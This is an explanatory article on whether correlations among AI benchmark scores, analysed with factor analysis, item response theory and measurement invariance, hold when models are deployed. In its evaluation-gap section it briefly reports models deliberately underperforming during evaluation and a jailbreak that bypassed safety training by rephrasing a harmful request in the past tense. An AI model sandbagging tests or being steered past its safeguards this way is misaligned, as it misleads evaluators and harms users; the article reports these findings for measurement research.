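# Do groupings of correlated AI benchmark scores hold when systems are deployed?

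## Benchmark scores, shared dimensions and deployment

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside researchers run benchmarks on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to compare models and track progress. Benchmarks cover mathematics, science questions, programming, work with long documents and much else. Their scores are strongly correlated, so a model that does well on one usually does well on most of the others. A few underlying dimensions, sometimes only one, can therefore summarise a large part of the results.

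If skill in mathematics and skill in programming rise together across models, a tester who has measured one already knows something about the other, and a forecaster can follow one number instead of dozens. But nearly all the scores behind this pattern come from laboratory tests. People who buy, regulate or rely on a model care about what happens with actual users, and the abilities might be related differently there. There is little direct evidence on whether they are.

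### The score matrix

Grouping benchmarks starts with a *score matrix*, a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark and a score in each cell. The models form the *model panel*. Here is a small invented example, with scores in per cent.

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions | Coding | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 42 | 18 | 56 |
| B | 31 | 49 | 39 | 67 |
| C | 50 | 58 | 45 | 74 |
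| D | 69 | 69 | 51 | 77 |
| E | 78 | 82 | 72 | 76 |

Two columns correlate when the models that score above average in one tend to score above average in the other. The correlation coefficient is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line. In the table, mathematics and coding correlate at 0.93. Even the weakest of the six pairs, science questions and long documents, correlates at 0.85.

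A correlation between two benchmarks compares scores across a set of models, so it cannot describe a single model, and a different set could give a different correlation on the same benchmarks. Two benchmarks can also correlate strongly when one is harder than the other. The average score is 70 on long documents and 45 on coding, but the scores correlate at 0.88.

Real score matrices are larger and have many missing entries. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard with 548 model configurations, where a configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Only 96 of them had scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks. Among those 96, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the distances between them, was 0.79. The research organisation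 Epoch AI reports a median of 0.73 for the benchmarks in its collection. Some of its pairs have as few as five models in common, and the models on one benchmark run from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart in time will fall in the same order on almost any test, so part of the agreement may reflect little more than the models' release dates.

The whole pattern of correlations across a model panel is the *capability structure*.

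### Factors, loadings and intercepts

To summarise the pattern, analysts suppose that something unobserved lies behind the scores. A *factor* is a variable that nobody measures directly and that an analyst infers from scores that vary together. In the simplest case, with one factor, each cell of the matrix breaks down as follows:

**score = intercept + loading × factor + error**

The *intercept* is a benchmark's expected score when the factor is at its reference value, usually zero. The *loading* is how much that score changes when the factor rises by one unit. Each benchmark has its own intercept and loading, and each model has its own value of the factor. The rest of each score is error, which includes luck and anything peculiar to that model on that benchmark.

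The invented table follows this equation, with factor values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for models A to E. Mathematics has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 15, so the equation predicts 50 + 15 × 2 = 80 for model E. The table has 78, so the error is −2. Long documents has an intercept of 70 and a loading of only 5, so the models' scores are much closer together in that column. With real data, the analyst doesn't know the factor values in advance and has to estimate them together with the loadings, on a scale whose zero and unit are set by convention.

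A *general factor* is one on which all or nearly all benchmarks load positively. A *group factor* is one that only some benchmarks share after accounting for the general factor. For example, several coding benchmarks might rise and fall together more than overall ability could explain. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied the equation, allowing for several factors, to more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard.

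The equation is much older than language models. It comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities and states of mind, where researchers have long had to ask whether a test works the same way in two groups or at two times. *An application of Bayesian measurement invariance to modelling cognition over time*, which deals with ageing adults, attaches a time index to the intercept and the loading as well as to the person's factor value. Between two rounds of a survey, a memory test's intercept drops if the test becomes harder for everybody, and its loading drops if the test comes to depend less on the underlying ability. The same notation works for AI systems, with testing and use replacing the two survey rounds. *Measurement invariance* means that the scores relate to the factors in the same way in both conditions, and it comes in several degrees of strictness.

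### One system, tested and used

An *evaluation condition* is a controlled test with fixed tasks, prompts, tools and scoring. A *deployment condition* is live use, with real users, changing tasks, a product's own software and real consequences. A coding assistant is a good example because detailed records exist for both conditions.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, illustrates what an evaluation condition is. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and removed those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, which left 500. Epoch AI explains that for each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and writes a patch. To count, the patch must pass two fixed sets of automated tests, one checking that the fault is gone and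 the other that everything else still works. The *harness*, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools, memory and limits, can stay the same for every model. The benchmark remains a useful illustration, although *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a February 2026 statement by OpenAI that it no longer measures coding ability at the frontier.

Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions at the start, whereas developers using coding agents often correct them along the way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with these agents, which can edit files and run commands on their own. Only 12.1% of the prompts asked for new code, while 18.2% asked for help in understanding existing code. Sessions typically ran over several turns, and users interrupted the agent or pushed back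 against its output in about half of all turns. The most common type of user had a stable goal and corrected the agent's work in detail as it progressed.

It is also not obvious what the score should be. A *field outcome* is a result measured in live use or in a close study of it, and Baumann and colleagues report more than one. Of all the code that the agents produced, 59.4% survived into the versions that developers saved. A language model rated transcripts of the same work for overall success on a scale of 0 to 100, and gave 87.5% of sessions 50 or more. The survival rate also depends on the user as much as on the agent. It rose to 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, but Baumann and colleagues cannot tell whether that code was better or the developers checked it less closely. These developers had chosen to publish their logs, so they are early adopters and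 may not resemble other users.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a second score matrix covered the same five models and the same four kinds of work, but contained results from live use. It could differ from the first in its average scores, its ranking of the models or its correlations. These are separate differences, though people tend to group them together as "benchmarks don't transfer".

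*Do average scores fall?* If every score in the invented table fell by ten points, model E would have 68 in mathematics and model A would have 8 in coding. A user would notice the difference, but the correlations would not change. A correlation depends only on how far each model lies from the average of each column, and when every model loses ten points, the average does too. In the equation, all four intercepts would drop by ten and the loadings would stay the same. The loss could also differ between columns. If coding fell by fifteen points and mathematics by five, all six correlations would still be the same, as long as every model lost the same amount within a column.

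Much of the best-known evidence on tests and practice concerns this sort of fall. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the automated tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had adopted. The decisions were hypothetical and the models could not respond to criticism, so the study is closer to deployment than the automated tests are, but does not measure it directly.

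*Does the ranking of models change?* If models B and D in the original table swap their entire rows, perhaps because B now runs inside a well-made product and D inside a poor one, the column averages and correlations stay the same, because the table holds the same five sets of scores under different names. But a company that chose D over B because of the test now has the weaker model. This is a failure of *predictive validity*, which is how well a test score predicts an outcome outside the test. METR's results suggest how such a reversal might start. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same number of patches that passed the automated tests, 61 and 60, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality, which maintainers check but the tests do not.

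*Do the correlations among abilities change?* If models A and D in the original table swap only their coding scores, A has 51 and D has 18. The average for coding is still 45, and the ranking of the five models by their mean score over the four columns doesn't change. But the correlation between mathematics and coding falls from 0.93 to 0.10, and the correlation between long documents and coding falls from 0.88 to slightly below zero. Mathematics scores would therefore have been a good guide to coding ability in the test but a poor one in use.

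| Invented condition | Average of all scores | Overall ranking, best first | Correlation of mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 56.25 | E, D, C, B, A | 0.93 |
| Every score ten points lower | 46.25 | E, D, C, B, A | 0.93 |
| B and D exchange all their scores | 56.25 | E, B, C, D, A | 0.93 |
| A and D exchange coding scores only | 56.25 | E, D, C, B, A | 0.10 |

One exchange has such a large effect only because there are five models; in a panel of a hundred it would have little effect. The ranking and the correlations are not wholly independent, since a rank correlation can change only if the order of the models changes in at least one column. But the overall ranking can stay the same when that happens, as it does in the last row, so the change is not visible from the overall ranking alone.

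Evidence on one of these questions is therefore weak evidence on the others. The 24-point gap in METR's study is a solid finding about averages, but the study covers only one kind of task, so it can't show whether results correlate across tasks. The sessions in *SWE-chat* also cover one line of work, and about 69% of them come from a single product. Testing the correlations directly would require deployment results for many models on several kinds of work, along with benchmark scores for the same models. No published study appears to have both for a large set of models, so the available evidence is mostly indirect, such as how the groupings differ between generations of models and how they change with test conditions.

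### The evaluation gap

Test results already guide decisions about systems in use, and there is good evidence that they are an imperfect guide. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel from over 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Its evidence runs to December 2025, so it predates the current models. The report most often describes tests that overstate performance, with systems doing impressively under controlled conditions and worse outside them.

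They attribute part of the gap to the benchmarks. Some models have trained on the questions later used to test them. Multiple-choice formats let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. In experiments, some models have also underperformed during evaluation, which would make a test understate their abilities.

Even a sound benchmark score may be a poor guide to behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still produced answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous.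 No set of tests can cover every use in advance. For example, researchers have bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that experts and governments increasingly agree the gap needs closing soon. Most of the findings behind that agreement concern averages, or models that perform alike in a test but differently in use. They do not settle whether abilities that correlate in tests still correlate in deployment. This matters most for untested abilities, because a developer who measures a few skills and assumes the rest is relying on those correlations. The developer could correct for a ten-point fall in every score without learning that one skill no longer correlated with the others.

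## How groupings are extracted from benchmark scores

An analyst has to make a choice at nearly every step in turning a score matrix into a statement such as "one factor explains most of the results". The first step is usually to put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average from its scores and dividing the results by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Every benchmark then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so none counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. The analyst then correlates every pair of columns, which gives a square table called the *correlation matrix*. Below is the correlation matrix for the invented table of five models and four benchmarks.

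| | Mathematics | Science questions | Coding | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Science questions | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Coding | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Long documents | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1 |

Any method that starts from this table can only describe how the benchmarks vary together, because the table doesn't include the averages or the names of the models.

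### Principal component analysis

In *principal component analysis*, the analyst replaces the benchmark columns with weighted sums of them, called components. The squares of each component's weights add up to 1. Under that constraint, the first component has the largest variance possible, and each later one has the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. There are as many components as benchmarks. A component's variance is its *eigenvalue*. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so with four benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 4.

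In the invented example, the largest eigenvalue is 3.75, so a single component accounts for 94% of the total variance. Its weights are nearly equal, so it is almost the same as a plain average of the four standardised scores. An analyst who keeps only this component reduces four columns to one and loses 6% of the variance. Forecasting methods called observational scaling laws start from a few leading components of this kind.

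### Factor analysis

Principal component analysis treats all variance alike, whether several benchmarks share it or it comes from luck or a quirk of one benchmark's scoring. *Factor analysis* separates the two. It uses the equation from the first section, without the intercepts, which disappear when the analyst standardises the columns. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other, then with one factor

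**correlation of two benchmarks = loading of one × loading of the other**

and with several uncorrelated factors, the analyst adds up these products over the factors. Fitting the model means finding loadings whose products come as close as possible to the actual correlations. For the invented table, loadings of 0.98 for mathematics, 0.98 for science questions, 0.96 for coding and 0.90 for long documents reproduce all six correlations to within 0.04.

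Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for long documents. The rest is specific to that benchmark. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the factor accounts for 91% of the variance. The first principal component accounts for slightly more, 94%, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. The "variance explained" percentages from the two methods therefore measure slightly different things.

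With more than one factor, the data don't determine the loadings uniquely. Suppose that mathematics loads 0.8 on a general factor and 0.4 on a second factor, and that coding loads 0.8 and −0.4. The implied correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48. A "mathematics factor" and a "coding factor" imply the same correlation if mathematics loads 0.85 and 0.28 on them and coding loads 0.28 and 0.85. Switching between these descriptions is called a *rotation*. Analysts usually choose the version in which each benchmark loads heavily on few factors, because its factors are easier to name. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated and an oblique one lets them correlate, but neither changes the fit to the data.

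### How many factors to keep

One old rule, the Kaiser rule, is to keep every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1, on the reasoning that a useful factor should account for more variance than a single benchmark does. But noise also produces eigenvalues above 1. In a table of random numbers with five rows and four columns, some columns will correlate by chance, and the largest eigenvalue is typically around 2.

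*Parallel analysis* uses this fact to decide how many factors to keep. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one, and records their eigenvalues. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the one in the same position in the random tables. In the invented example, the first factor passes easily, with an eigenvalue of 3.75. The second cannot pass, because the remaining eigenvalues add up to only 0.25.

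Parallel analysis can miss a real but modest second factor when the first is very strong, which matters for benchmarks. The eigenvalues have a fixed sum, so a very strong first factor leaves little for the others. The random tables have no strong first factor, so their second eigenvalue can be larger than the one from the benchmark scores.

### What studies of whole benchmarks have found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in an early study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public benchmark suite. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, well below what later studies report. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. Reading and summarising loaded mostly on one factor, predicting the next word on another,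 and mathematics and pattern puzzles on a third. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance.

The factor model fit poorly. Its RMSEA, which measures how far the correlations it implies are from the observed ones, was 0.26, and analysts traditionally want 0.06 or less. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which also gave three factors. More than half of the language models also came from two companies, so they are hardly independent of each other. Nine were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and eight came from Cohere. The factors were moderately correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, which is consistent with a general factor above them.

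Ilić and Gignac (2024) reported such a factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, where it accounted for about 66% of the variance. In the subtitle, they ask whether the pattern indicates intelligence or achievement, but the correlations cannot establish which.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report the most factors, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks, with three prompts per task, and had another language model grade the 19 tasks that call for free text. Factor analysis gave eight uncorrelated factors, for which language models proposed names such as "general language understanding" and "graduate-level reasoning". Tasks with the same format often loaded on different factors, as a set of hard science questions and a set of trivia questions did. Summarising news and extracting answers from a passage, however, loaded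 on the same factor.

The count of eight factors is open to doubt. Maimon and colleagues chose it using a threshold of 85% of the variance and the Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1. By a standard approximation, a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns would have about 18 such eigenvalues, so the rule can easily keep factors that reflect only noise. Some of the eight factors are also weak. No task loads above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement, so that factor accounts for at most about 14% of any task's variance.

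Maimon and colleagues tested the stability of their solution. When they left out 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared within 14 degrees of their original directions. Leaving out any one task turned the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. These results suggest that no single odd model or task produced the factors. They are weaker evidence that the factors would appear in a new panel, because each rerun keeps most of the same data, including any accidental correlations.

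Maimon and colleagues also argue that factor analysis suits benchmarks better than principal component analysis. Their main outside evidence is Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. For 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated at 0.73 with the Arena ratings, against 0.28 for the average of the principal components. But a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86, so the Arena result gives little support to either method. The principal components also stayed stable when models and tasks were removed. Maimon and colleagues interpreted this as insensitivity, although they had counted stability in favour of their own factors.

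A more recent study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), used parallel analysis and found only one factor in the results of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Each benchmark had scores for more than 100 models. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

The general factor in this study is hard to dispute, but the absence of other factors is less certain. The general factor accounts for 75% of the variance, so the other nine eigenvalues sum to only about 2.5. In random tables of this size the second eigenvalue is about 1.3, so a second factor would have needed roughly half of the remaining variance to pass. Three coding benchmarks with a modest common element would not produce a factor that large.

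The ten benchmarks may also resemble each other more than abilities in general do. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists use on people. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. One test, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract puzzles. The 0.87 figure is based on six models, so it is only a hint that a wider choice of tests could reveal another factor.

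Correlations can also be informative without a factor model. Epoch AI found an overall median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which it sorted by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones (one paragraph of Epoch's write-up reverses the two figures). Subject matter therefore makes some difference, but mathematics and coding benchmarks still rank models similarly. One would expect this pattern if there were a strong general factor and weak group factors.

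### Modelling single questions

All these studies use a single score for each model on each benchmark. This causes problems when models were tested on different benchmarks, which is often the case, and when a benchmark is very easy or very hard. Scores cannot go above 100%, so the strongest models bunch together at the top of an easy benchmark, and their scores no longer have a straight-line relationship with scores on a harder one. Correlations between benchmarks then depend partly on difficulty. Maimon and colleagues noticed a similar effect when a test of paraphrases in news text and a test on legal contracts loaded on the same factor, which they attributed to both tests being fairly easy.

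*Item response theory* deals with these problems by modelling single questions, or *items*. It comes from educational testing, and as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, psychologists developed it to distinguish true ability from the difficulty of the test. In its two-parameter version,

**probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))**

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which says how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and has the shape of a flattened S.

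A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for a question with a discrimination of 1 and 88% for a question with a discrimination of 2. At a discrimination of 1, moving from four to five units above the difficulty raises the chance only from 98% to 99%. Multiplying out the bracket gives a × θ − a × b, so the discrimination a corresponds to a loading and −a × b to an intercept. This is factor analysis for right-or-wrong answers, with an S-curve instead of a straight line.

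Two models' ability estimates can now be compared even if the models answered different questions, as long as enough other models link the two sets of questions. The difficulty estimates can also be related to the time people need for the same tasks, as *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) does after fitting the two-parameter model to AI systems' results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. It puts models from different years on one scale, although a benchmark that was hard for the older ones may be trivial for the newer ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, describes its statistical model as similar in spirit to item response theory. Leaving out error, the equation is

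**score of model m on benchmark b = σ(αᵇ × (Cₘ − Dᵇ))**

where Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵇ the benchmark's difficulty and αᵇ its slope. Epoch AI compares capability to the Elo rating of a chess player and difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle.

The index draws on 41 benchmarks, and Epoch estimates their difficulties from model scores rather than setting them by hand. If several models have been tested on both an older and a newer benchmark, and all score lower on the newer one, the fit assigns the newer one a higher difficulty. This overlap puts models tested only on the newer benchmark on the same scale as models tested only on the older one. Epoch now estimates all these values with Bayesian methods, which also give an uncertainty range for each.

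The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both the zero point and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the equation predicts a score of 27% for a model at 130 and 73% for one at 150. Between 170 and 180, the predicted score rises only from 95% to 98%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that uses the index as a toy model, argues that a benchmark made of equally hard questions is very sensitive to capability near that difficulty but barely sensitive elsewhere. Spreading out the difficulties widens the range of capability the benchmark can measure, but leaves fewer questions at each level and so makes the measurement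 noisier there.

This equation assumes a single dimension of capability. Two models with the same capability must have the same expected score on every benchmark, so if one is better at coding and the other at mathematics, the difference can only count as error. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its field. The index correlates strongly with most of the benchmarks used to build it, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.46, but this is largely because it is built from them.

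Epoch itself has described a second component beyond general capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a more basic problem with putting people and models on the same scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single difficulty value fits both. The post replaces the single capability with four, using a version of item response theory that gives each test-taker several abilities.

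### Six structures for more than 4,000 models

Most of the studies above derive the factors from the data. In *confirmatory factor analysis*, the analyst specifies in advance which items load on which factors, then tests how well each proposed grouping reproduces the data. Hardy and colleagues used this method in *AI Cartography* on 4,287 models submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, instruction following, a mixture of hard reasoning tasks, and "soft" reasoning over several steps.

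The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, far too many to analyze at once, so the researchers drew a small random sample from each benchmark and fitted six structures to the answers. They repeated this 400 times with new samples. A structure that only suited a lucky selection of questions would not keep fitting well across the repetitions.

| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit to correlations (RMSEA, lower is better) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC, higher is better) |
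|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Single general factor | One factor behind every question | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor that affects questions only through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One factor per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general factor plus one factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.05 | 0.95 |
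| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark factors can correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

AUC is the chance that the fitted structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Hardy and colleagues prefer the *bifactor model*. In the notation of item response theory, it says that

**probability of a correct answer = σ(a₀ × g + a₁ × s − b)**

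where g is the model's general ability and s is whatever else it brings to that particular benchmark. Each question has its own discrimination for the general factor, a₀, and for its benchmark's factor, a₁. In this version b stands outside the bracketed ability terms, so it works as an intercept with the sign reversed.

The case for this structure depends on both columns of the table. The model with independent factors predicts held-out answers just as well, but it gets the correlations between benchmarks badly wrong because it sets them to zero. The correlated bifactor model matches the correlations most closely but predicts held-out answers much less well, a typical sign that a model is flexible enough to fit noise in the sample. Even the bifactor model fits only moderately by the usual standards. Its score on the CFI, another common index of fit, is 0.84, below the customary cut-off of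 0.95. Hardy and colleagues reply that such cut-offs were calibrated on much smaller samples. They also acknowledge that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has checked whether this happens with language models.

Scores for the general factor are also much more reliable than scores for the others. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in a factor score that isn't noise. It was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the instruction-following factor and 0.62 for the mathematics factor, but between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four. Once general ability is accounted for, little of what most of these benchmarks measure about a model can be distinguished from chance.

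Models' scores on the benchmark factors seem to depend heavily on training. Models that used a chat template, the fixed layout for a conversation between a user and an assistant, scored 1.82 units higher on the instruction-following factor and 1.03 lower on the soft-reasoning factor, after adjustment for size and other features. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between the two abilities. But the data are observational, and the soft-reasoning estimate was much less stable across samples of questions.

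#### What is left over among the questions

If the factors capture everything the questions have in common, then among models with equal factor values, success on one question should not help predict success on another. Psychometricians call this *local independence*, and it failed under all six structures. Pairs of questions remained correlated, and the structures generally underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related.

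Some shared trait outside the factors could produce this. For example, a model that ignores the required answer format will fail questions in several benchmarks at once, however well it reasons. The researchers also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The bifactor model's CFI fell by only about 0.05. Grouping questions by benchmark therefore captures only part of what they share beyond general ability, and a group factor named after a benchmark may not represent the skill its name suggests.

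#### What "deployment" means in this study

Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance of the leaderboard scores, which include one score per model and benchmark, among several sources. Each source's share is a portion of the variance in scores, not in factors.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| "Deployment" | 1.9% |
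| Combinations of these | about 27% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% |

The largest share only reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others. "Contributor" mostly means the account that submitted the model, which is a proxy for unrecorded choices about training data and tuning.

The study uses "deployment" to mean the type of post-training, such as whether a model is a raw base model or a chat model, along with technical features like merging several models into one or storing the weights at lower precision. It did not measure live use, since every score comes from the same automated test software. The 1.9% of variance attributed to deployment is therefore no evidence that real deployment makes little difference. Even in the study's sense of the word, the effect of deployment depended on the benchmark. This interaction accounts for another 4.9% of the variance, more than twice as much as deployment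 alone, and unlike a uniform effect, it can change the correlations between benchmarks.

#### The reshuffled top of the leaderboard

Ranking the models by the general factor gives much the same order as the leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 10% are also in the top 10% by the general factor, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% is also in the top 1% by the general factor. For the bottom 1%, the overlap is 64%.

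Scores at the top are close together, so small advantages on one benchmark can decide the order. Many of the entries are also variants or mergers of a few base models. Part of the change in order may come from the method, since the estimates of general ability account for a model's size, post-training and contributor. Buyers can still use the leaderboard average to get a rough idea of a model's level, but it is a poor way to pick the best one.

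### Why the number of factors differs

| Study | Models | Data | How it settled the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 task scores | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 task scores | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmark scores | Parallel analysis | One factor |
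| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | Answers to samples of questions from six benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | A general factor and six benchmark factors |

These results look incompatible, but much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the studies.

A general factor is stronger when the models in the panel vary more widely in ability. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and an independent part specific to the benchmark, which has a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 4 in the panel, two benchmarks correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. In a narrower panel where its variance is 1, the same two benchmarks correlate at 0.5, although their scores depend on ability in the same way.

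A group factor can appear only if several benchmarks share it, so the choice of benchmarks limits which factors can appear. Burnell and colleagues could find a factor for predicting text because four of their tasks measured this ability. Later studies mostly used tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, so that factor was unlikely to appear again.

The Kaiser rule tends to keep many factors, while parallel analysis tends to keep few when the first factor is strong. Rotation also affects how a general factor appears. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, so a general tendency for all scores to rise together has to be spread over several of them. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate, and those correlations contain part of what another analyst would call a general factor. The number of factors alone therefore doesn't show whether a general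 factor is present.

The last difference is whether the analysis uses benchmark totals or answers to single questions. In a table of totals, each benchmark is one column, and any variation it doesn't share with other columns is treated as error. In a table of answers to single questions, that same variation appears in dozens of columns and becomes its own factor. The single factor found by Haznitrama and colleagues and the seven found by Hardy and colleagues could therefore describe the same set of models. Researchers comparing a test with live use would need to keep the models, tasks, method and level of detail the same in both, because changing any of these can change the number of factors even when the relationships between abilities stay the same.

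## How to test whether two conditions share a structure

The right method depends on whether the two conditions share any tasks. Suppose the same models attempt the same hundred bug reports in a benchmark's standard harness and then inside a commercial coding assistant. Each task then has two sets of scores, and an analyst can test for measurement invariance by checking whether both sets relate to the factors in the same way. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they give patients the same questionnaire on paper, on a tablet and over an automated telephone line. *Score equivalence of paper-, tablet-, and interactive voice response system-based versions* treats equivalence as something to establish before comparing scores between versions.

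Live use usually produces different kinds of results from benchmarks, such as the share of an agent's code that developers keep. The two datasets then have no tasks in common, so the analyst has no matching loadings to compare and needs a joint factor model or a test of predictive validity.

Most of these methods come from comparisons between groups of people. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, list measurement invariance among the principles that tests must meet, but note that researchers mostly discuss it when language models are used to assess humans. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, also apply it to a single group on different occasions, which is closer to testing one panel of models in two conditions.

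### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

For each task, the analyst writes the factor equation twice:

**score in the test = ν₁ + λ₁ × F₁ + error**

**score in use = ν₂ + λ₂ × F₂ + error**

Here ν is the task's intercept, λ is its loading and F is the model's factor value. The three standard levels of invariance place more and more restrictions on these numbers.

| Level | What must be the same in both conditions | What an analyst can then compare |
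|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tasks load on which factors | The broad groupings, but no quantities |
| Metric | Also every loading (λ₁ = λ₂) | How much the factors vary and how they relate to each other |
| Scalar | Also every intercept (ν₁ = ν₂) | Average factor values |

Configural invariance fails if, for example, debugging tasks load on a coding factor in the test but on an instruction-following factor in use. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, this may happen because the conditions measure different things or because different sets of tasks measure the same thing. Scores are not comparable in either case.

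With metric invariance, one unit of the factor means the same in both conditions. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that researchers can then compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients. They still can't compare averages, because a task's average score is ν + λ × (average of F), and so between the two conditions it changes by

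**(ν₂ − ν₁) + λ × (change in the average of F)**

The bracket disappears only if the intercepts are equal. A drop in ability then lowers each task's average in proportion to its loading.

In the invented table of five models, mathematics has a loading of 15 and long documents a loading of 5. If the models became one unit less able in use, their scores would fall by 15 points in mathematics and 5 in long documents. Lower ability alone therefore can't explain the scenario where every score falls by ten points. The intercepts must have changed, so scalar invariance fails even though metric invariance holds.

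In another scenario, models A and D exchange their coding scores. If the factor values stay between −2 and 2, coding's loading falls from 12 to about 2, so metric invariance fails too.

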